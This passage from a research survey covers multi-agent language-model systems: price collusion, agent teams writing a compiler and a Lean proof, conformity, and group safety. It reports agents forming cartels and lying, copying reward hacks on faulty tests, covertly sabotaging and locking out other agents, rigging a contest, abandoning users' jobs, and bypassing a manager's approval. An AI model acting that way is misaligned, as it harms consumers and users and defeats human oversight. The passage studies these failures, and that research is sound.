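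The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cut. When one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's price in the next round was about 1 cent lower with the first instructions and about 0.2 cents lower with the second. This pattern is consistent with punishment, but the agents chose these prices themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a response to a forced cut.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched prices to the penny through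 a public listings board.

The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because competing sellers may match prices too, and agents running on the same model often make the same choice independently. Forcing one agent to cut its price could show whether the others would retaliate.

Sellers can also avoid competition without matching prices. *Institutional AI* describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models could sell several products and divided the markets among themselves, again without communicating.

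Training influences how willing agents are to collude and deceive. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude agents formed illegal cartels and lied in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Training meant to protect an agent from exploitation may therefore also make it more willing to exploit others.

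### The law in the United States and Europe

Competition law mainly targets contact between competitors. High prices alone are usually not illegal, and Clark and Ershov write that a company's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions. The two Q-learning programs, which only observed each other's prices, are therefore the hardest case for the authorities.

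In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a "meeting of the minds". *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, explains how the Justice Department applies this to software. Daniel Glad, who led the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said the crucial question was whether competitors had agreed among themselves, not merely whether they used the same supplier, which could be a language model. They may have agreed if each knew that its confidential data would shape the prices recommended to the others.

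Courts have reached different conclusions in such cases. In December 2024, a Seattle court allowed a price-fixing case involving the software company Yardi to proceed. Courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. In November 2025, the Justice Department settled its civil case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. RealPage may now use only rental data at least 12 months old and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

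Criminal liability is less certain. According to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*, no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, and a 2015 case ended in a plea deal. In Glad's view, intent depends on what people knew when they chose to rely on a system. That would cover an owner who knowingly uses agents to fix prices. It is less clear whether it would cover an owner who did not know that the agents had agreed on minimum prices, as Anthropic's agents did.

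European law covers more than agreements. An EU official quoted by MLex said that authorities need only show that competitors exchanged sensitive information or engaged in "concerted" practices. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Pricing Emerges as Enforcement Priority for EU and UK Antitrust Regulators* (2025) says that EU and UK authorities can act without proving an express meeting of minds. The Eturas case, described in Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*, established that coordination through a shared IT system can be illegal even without an explicit agreement.

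Enforcement in Europe has begun more recently. Conventus Law reports that the UK authority announced an investigation in March 2026 into three hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a data company. According to Paul Weiss' *Practical Tips for Businesses*, the European Commission had several confidential investigations under way. The UK case again concerns shared information, so it may not settle how the law treats separate programs that respond only to public prices.

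Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand a company's pricing software and test it in a simulated version of its market, where they could force a price cut and observe the response. For a language model, they would also need the exact instructions it was given, since a few sentences can change the prices it sets. Asking the model is no substitute for testing it. GPT-4's output was no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

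## Teams of language-model agents that write software and proofs

The pricing agents worked for rival sellers, so each could gain at another's expense. Agents that one developer assigns to write a program together share a goal, and if their instructions are compatible, they only have to solve the coordination problem. Each is a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, for example by editing files or running code. Unlike ants, these agents can read a plan, write messages and check each other's work, but developers have still had to arrange much of the teamwork themselves.

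Three large projects from 2026 show what they arranged. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. The agents wrote a compiler, which translates programs in the language C into instructions for a processor. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports on a web browser that agents wrote at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. In the third project, Anthropic had agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The table gives some of the costs in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write:

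| | C compiler | Web browser | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents working at once** | 16 | Hundreds | Dozens |
| **Time** | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| **Lines of code** | 100,000 | Over 1 million | 13 million |
| **Cost** | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens | About 6 billion output tokens |

### A compiler without a central coordinator

The compiler team consisted of 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6. No agent directed the others, and they had no way to send messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code and repeated the same cycle:

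1. The agent chooses a task and claims it by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder.
2. If another agent has already claimed the task, git, the system that stores the shared code and its history, rejects the claim. The agent then chooses something else.
3. The agent does the work, merges it with the changes that others have made in the meantime, uploads the result and deletes its lock file.
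4. A new session starts with an empty memory, and the cycle repeats.

The sessions coordinated through stigmergy, as termites do when building. A new session learned the state of the project from notes that earlier sessions had left in the shared files.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. While hundreds of them were failing independently, each agent could pick a different one to fix and could tell it had made progress when that test passed. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program.

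The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, an agent could compile more of the files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

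The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three types of processor and compile the game Doom. But it still needs GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on PC processors, because the agents' own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which produce the final program file, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's. The compiled programs also run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations off.

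Some faults came from how the team worked. Agents often wrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and gave others tasks such as documentation. Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks for every change, but could not fully solve the problem.

### Equal agents and planners at Cursor

Cursor's team also began with agents of equal status. They coordinated through a shared file that showed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock this file before claiming a task. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others failed while holding it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

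The developers then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or a whole feature, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

Giving the agents separate roles solved most of these problems. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Hundreds of workers could then add to the same code with few conflicts.

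More hierarchy did not always help. The developers had also created an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The workers could already resolve such conflicts themselves.

Lin reports that some agents still ran far too long and that the system needed regular fresh starts to keep agents from drifting off course. The browser's quality is hard to judge because Lin gives its size but no test results. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) mentions critics who accused the browser project of relying heavily on existing open-source software.

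### Why the two projects seem to disagree

Sixteen equal agents did well in Anthropic's compiler project, while twenty did badly at Cursor, although both teams used locks. One reason is that each task in Anthropic's project had its own lock file, so an agent blocked only others trying to claim the same task, whereas every claim at Cursor went through a single file. If a task takes an agent ten minutes and the agent holds that single lock for four of them, the team can finish at most 15 tasks an hour however many agents it has, which is what two and a half agents could do without waiting.

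Cursor's agents still avoided hard problems after the developers replaced the lock, so waiting cannot be the whole explanation. The compiler team had a long list of failing tests, each a separate task with a clear end. According to Lin, the right way to divide a large project is not obvious at the start, and none of the equal agents took charge of it.

When the compiler team ran out of separate tasks, it got stuck as well. Carlini's test with GCC then gave the agents different things to work on, as the planners had done at Cursor. Both projects suggest that agents can divide separate tasks among themselves but need someone to supply those tasks first. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the teams used different models and instructions, and neither tried the other's method on its own project.

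### A shared map for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, whose checker verifies every step, including those that mathematicians would skip as obvious.

The checker gives agents immediate and reliable feedback, but in the first attempts Anthropic's agents still lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively after some early success. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that the agents also duplicated work. These attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated text.

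The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform built around a shared map of which theorems depend on which. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* how the platform divides the work. An agent can prove theorem A by assuming unproved statements B and C, which then become open tasks on the map. Another agent can work on B from its statement alone, without loading or checking the proof of A. Nobody can change a statement once it is on the platform, so a proof of B can be used wherever other agents have relied on B. The platform marks A as proved once agents have proved both B and C.

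When agents share a set of files, by contrast, a change to one theorem forces the computer to recheck everything that depends on it, and agents editing the same files interfere with one another. The map also helped agents decide what to attempt next, and the plain-language description of each entry let them search for results to reuse. The agents proved the last open statement on the evening of the eleventh day, which completed the proofs of the theorems that depended on it, including Fermat's, within seconds.

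The checker could not stop agents from wasting time on false statements. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on an argument. Another agent calculated the case in question and found a counterexample before anyone began a proof that relied on the lemma.

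People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. Afterwards they recompiled all 29,511 theorems, and the proof passed two independent checking tools. Its weaknesses are in how the agents wrote it. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents proved several famous theorems only in the restricted form needed for this proof. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files had to be repaired individually. Much of the duplication comes from letting agents work on each theorem in isolation, which also allowed so many of them to work at once.

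Anthropic used an internal model for this run, so the model has no list price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices a later model at $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output alone would cost about $240,000.

### How much the platform contributed

The failed attempts suggest that the map was decisive, but they were not a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues also lack a controlled comparison for their smaller projects. On Prove2Me, six agents formalised a textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines on two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400. Gloeckle and colleagues had formalised a different textbook in a week, producing 130,000 lines with 30,000 agent runs that cost about $100,000. The costs are not directly comparable, because one is a flat subscription fee and the other depends on use. The Prove2Me team also had newer models, and Chen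 and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the platform using their data.

Gloeckle and colleagues organised their agents like a human software team. Some agents wrote statements, others supplied proofs, and reviewers checked each proposed change for mathematical accuracy and code quality. Approved changes joined a single queue for testing before they entered the shared code. The queue became a bottleneck, as the lock had at Cursor. The shared code was often different by the time a change reached the front, so the agent had to revise its work and queue again. Prove2Me avoids this because proofs of different theorems do not alter the same files.

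*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the Fermat proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic says this took 30 hours. A specialised platform is therefore not essential for a stronger model, although the agents still had a common record of the work. The model, the tools and the number of agents all changed together, so this run does not show how much each mattered.

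### Searching for flaws together and apart

Researchers can find out what cooperation adds by comparing a team with the same agents working separately, as Dorigo and Gambardella did with their simulated ants. Anthropic tried this in August 2026 with a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In the cooperative version, 45 agents received identical instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. In the other version, the researchers assigned each agent a part of the code to search independently.

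With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the cooperating agents used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. About half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories to which the researchers had directed the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the number of core-code flaws found per token.

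Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the methods complemented each other. The cooperating agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw without being told to. This useful behaviour emerged from the group, but the experiment does not show how much it contributed. The cooperating agents could also search wherever they liked, which may explain much of their success. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens.

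### Eighty agents and one game

Agents looking for flaws hardly depend on each other, because a flaw that one agent misses does not spoil another's work. Anthropic therefore set a harder task, in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each team ran on one of five models and had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the code, an agent had to submit a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before someone merges it.

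All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and speeds unsuitable for people. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games. The results on how the teams worked are more informative. Anthropic measured teamwork by the share of pull requests that the team merged and by how much agents contributed to files that others had also written.

Agents running on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but seldom merged their changes. The share of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the teams grew. With 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged only a few. Teams running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but the typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

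Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had mostly learned to work separately, which a developer who looked only at the number of conflicts would mistake for cooperation. Working separately makes sense if the parts of a project fit together anyway, as theorems do on Prove2Me, but in a game, people or agents have to make the parts fit.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. It told some teams only to work together, gave others a list of roles, and in a third version named one agent chief executive, whose assignments the others had to accept. These differences had little effect. This seems to contradict Cursor's experience, but Cursor's developers built the roles into the system, with planners that produced tasks and workers that only carried them out. An agent named chief executive in the instructions may still divide the work badly.

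### A comparison of five arrangements

The large projects differed in too many ways to show which arrangement works best. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task, then checks and combines the results.
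- In a decentralised team, agents debate over several rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also talk to one another.

The researchers tested each arrangement on six sets of tasks with eight or nine models, which makes 260 configurations. They kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same, so each member of a team had less to work with than a single agent. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the relative change with two kinds of team:

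| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| **Web research** | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| **Software repair** | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study news about regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. With this division, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The planning tasks come from the video game Minecraft, in which players make objects from materials in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent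 to the recipe, a second to the list of available materials and a third to the crafting. Only the crafting needed an agent, so the team used its budget on messages.

Decentralised teams did best in web research and office tasks, with gains of 9.2% and 5.6%. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, so a team is no better on average than a single agent with the same budget. The developers of the compiler and the Fermat proof instead spent more as they added agents, to finish projects that would have taken one agent far too long.

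### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams limited this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. For example, independent agents failed at 63% of tasks on average and single agents at 53%, a ratio of 1.2. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

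The researchers combined these measurements in a formula for predicting how well a given team will do. On configurations held back for testing, the formula accounted for about 37% of the variation in success. A much simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little. The formula was better at choosing between arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks used to build the formula, and the researchers found it hard to predict success rates on a set not used to build it.

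Their best-supported finding is that teams add little when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the table, a centralised team did worse than a single agent on all three sets of tasks above this level. A low single-agent success rate does not guarantee that a team will do better, as the command-line tasks show. The researchers used only 20 tasks each for software repair and command-line work, so each of these two results is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

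### Later studies with newer models

The newest models in that comparison date from 2025. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in teams of up to five. Each team had twenty small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on other tasks.

Computer scientists have a formula for the most that division of labour can save, called Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel, a team of s agents can be at most

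1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one agent. With five agents, this limit is 3.6 if p is 0.9, 1.7 if p is 0.5 and 1.2 if p is 0.2. As the formula predicts, the teams gained most when the tasks were largely independent and hardly at all when most of them formed a chain. This agrees with the contrast between financial analysis and planning.

The researchers also compared teams given assigned tasks in advance with teams that divided up the tasks themselves. Teams with assigned tasks were typically 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while teams that organised themselves were 0.88 times as fast. The self-organised teams also failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks. Their members edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work or started on a task before the tasks it depended on were complete. Cursor's first team, which used mostly older models,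 had similar problems.

Self-organisation had one advantage, which was that other agents could take over tasks a slow agent had not yet started. The typical wait for the slowest member was 1.4 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 when tasks were assigned in advance. Assigning tasks in advance also requires knowing them all beforehand, which was possible in these exercises but seldom is in a large project.

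In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 settings ranging from full central control to full decentralisation, using five agents and one model. In five of six comparisons, some intermediate setting scored higher than both extremes. This is weaker evidence for intermediate settings than it seems, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate, and one of them would come first in about five of six comparisons even if the setting made no difference. The best setting also varied with the kind of task.

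*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence because it tests a specific design. The agents share a map of tasks and dependencies, similar to the one on Prove2Me. A lead agent draws the first version. Workers can claim any task whose prerequisites are complete, and can propose new tasks they discover. The lead decides whether to accept these proposals and can take a task back from a stalled agent.

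The researchers compared this design with four others in 300 trials of data analysis, debugging and programming, using Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in teams of five. The design averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for teams of equal agents and 70% for teams whose leader assigned all the work. These differences are small relative to the margins of error, but the design clearly used fewer tokens than the others. The design with the next-lowest token use had the same kind of map, but nobody could change it once work had begun, and it needed almost twice as many tokens.

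## Copying, conformity and conflict among language-model agents

Most of the teams that wrote software and proofs consisted of copies of one model. This is convenient for developers, but every member has the same habits, and a habit that does little harm in one agent can make the whole group fail. Groups can also fail because agents follow their team-mates too readily, or because each carries out its own orders without regard for the others.

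### Agents that choose alike

In an early version of the game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of the same two projects. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

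Similarity among members helps a group when they all need to do the same thing, which may be why teams of copies were best at pushing large tokens in the robot experiments. But it causes trouble when members need to do different things or share something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. As at the lake, each agent gains by taking more than the others. In a more varied group, some members might have held back.

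In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Players certain to make the same move do best by cooperating, because with Axelrod's payoffs they get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect. But similarity between agents only makes their moves match and does not make them cooperate.

Copies are also less useful as a second opinion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive a formula for how many independent agents a group is worth. If the overlap between answers stays the same as the group grows, N agents are worth

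N / (1 + c(N − 1))

independent ones, where c measures the overlap. If c is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. No group, however large, is worth more than five. The general formula also covers groups in which the overlap shrinks with size, and these have no such ceiling.

### Agreement without a reason

Agents can also become alike by watching one another. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) divided groups of agents evenly between two meaningless options. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked which option it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier choices, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

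Most of the ten models did so anyway. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first option approximately followed the formula

P = ½ (tanh(βm) + 1)

Here m is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. The next agent has a 60% probability of choosing that option if β is 1, and 77% if β is 3. Each such choice enlarges the majority, so the process has the same positive feedback as the ants' choice of a branch.

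The formula also explains why large groups have more difficulty agreeing. Even when all the others agree, an agent chooses the opposite option with probability 1/(e^(2β) + 1), which is about 1 in 400 if β is 3. A group of 50 is therefore unanimous most of the time, but a group of 1,000 typically has two or three dissenters. Full agreement is likely only if β exceeds about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

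For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. The largest group likely to agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place" for cooperation, but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

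The same tendency can hold a group to an opinion that its members do not favour. A follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. It adds a model's own preference h to the formula, which becomes ½ (tanh(β(m + h)) + 1). If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its favoured opinion 69% of the time, but only 4% of the time when all the others hold the opposite opinion. A group that starts with the opposite opinion can therefore keep it for a very long time.

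With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed such a trap. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the researchers removed the added agents. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers call these traps misalignment, meaning only that a group ends up with a different opinion, harmful or not, from the one it would reach from an even start.

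Larger groups can also become more predictable if agents meet in pairs instead of seeing everyone's choice. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), paired agents each chose one of two words and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. GPT-4o agents initially had no preference between the words in one pair, but groups of three settled on the same word in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. With another pair, individual Llama agents favoured one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. A developer who tested only single agents or very small groups would have predicted the wrong result.

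In these experiments neither option was better, but conformity also matters when there is a right answer. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while other facts, each known to only one member, showed that the other option was better. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of cases, but groups on the other models were right in only 17% to 36%. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that an agent's accuracy fell as the group arguing against it grew.

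### How cheating spreads

Conformity is more dangerous when agents copy something forbidden. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct solution could not pass it. They could submit a correct solution or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to get round the test.

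When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a record of each other's work, where solutions that passed the tests were marked as accepted. Of the agents that saw a team-mate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. In one comparison with two other models, a single accepted cheat had a large effect on all three:

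| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which the record contained an accepted cheat.

In the first round of one experiment, a third of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

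Agents might copy an accepted cheat because it seems to be permitted, or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid separated the two by changing only what was recorded about the cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so apparent permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated, so catching a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

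The effect was strongest within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, with an empty record, in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases, close to the 32% without exposure.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study larger groups. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, no agent cheated apart from the planted one. Copying may not explain the whole increase on the first problem, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest team-mates fail, while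 none did when the record was empty.

Warnings from honest agents helped, but their timing mattered. When an agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of the other agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% cheated if it was already marked as accepted.

Imitation may also have contributed to a 2026 incident that Anderson describes, in which OpenAI test agents coordinated without permission and cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

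### Three agents with incompatible orders

Groups can also fail when agents stick to their own instructions. Prompted by behaviour seen in real use, Anthropic had three copies of the same model each convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, the agents did not know that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

Each order was harmless, but the three were incompatible. Agents on every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They undid each other's work and blocked each other's access, often covertly. Anthropic recorded whether one agent ended the conflict by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict continued:

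- With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.
- With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most runs reached some kind of settlement within two hours.
- With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement.

In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in notes, removed their harmful programs and asked a person to decide. Communication usually helps little when interests conflict, but here the conflict came entirely from the orders, which a person could change.

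The 98% figure describes only how the Mythos 5 runs ended. In some runs, one agent shut the others out and only later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

A truce also does not ensure that users get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers abandoned the jobs their users had given them. In one run, an agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version.

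### Why good conduct does not carry over to the group

Any one of the three agents could have converted the program on its own. Anderson argues more generally that many safety properties do not carry over from the members to the group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people stop or correct it.

In the single-agent model, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which the person knows but the agent can only estimate. The person approves with probability e^(u/k)/(e^(u/k) + 1), where a larger k means the person makes more mistakes. If k is 1, for example, the person has a 73% chance of approving an action worth 1. Waiting helps prevent harmful actions, but the person sometimes blocks good ones.

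If the agent's estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2k)

An agent therefore waits only when it is uncertain. If σ² and k are both 1, it waits as long as it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose that two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can approve or stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table shows the value that agent 1 and agent 2 expect, in that order:

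| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, the manager may run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by bypassing the manager, which raises its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41. Agent 2 then does better by bypassing the manager too, which raises its expected value from 0.03 to 0.10. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both expect less than if they had both waited.

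The problem disappears if the campaigns' combined value is the sum of their individual values. Agent 2's campaign then adds the same amount whatever agent 1 does, so it cannot affect agent 1's choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible, however many agents it has.

A small departure from simple addition can break this result. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone. But if the other agent is already running its campaign, the first agent expects 0.55 from running its own, so it acts without approval.

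The proof shows that a group can fail even when each member behaves well, but not how often this happens. In the main example, agent 1 gains only 0.02 by acting first. The agents also decide at the same time, cannot communicate and do not learn from each other's behaviour. If they knew all the values and the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting.

Experimental evidence also supports the broader claim. In a study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents, even though the developers had trained each agent to behave well.

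### Identical agents and artificial settings

These experiments may exaggerate the danger, because their designers used identical agents and conditions that made failure likely. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be copies of Claude. In the agreement studies, neither option was correct. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used problems for which no honest solution could pass. Without an example or the sentence about acceptance, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. Such experiments are good evidence of how a failure can develop, but not of how common it is.

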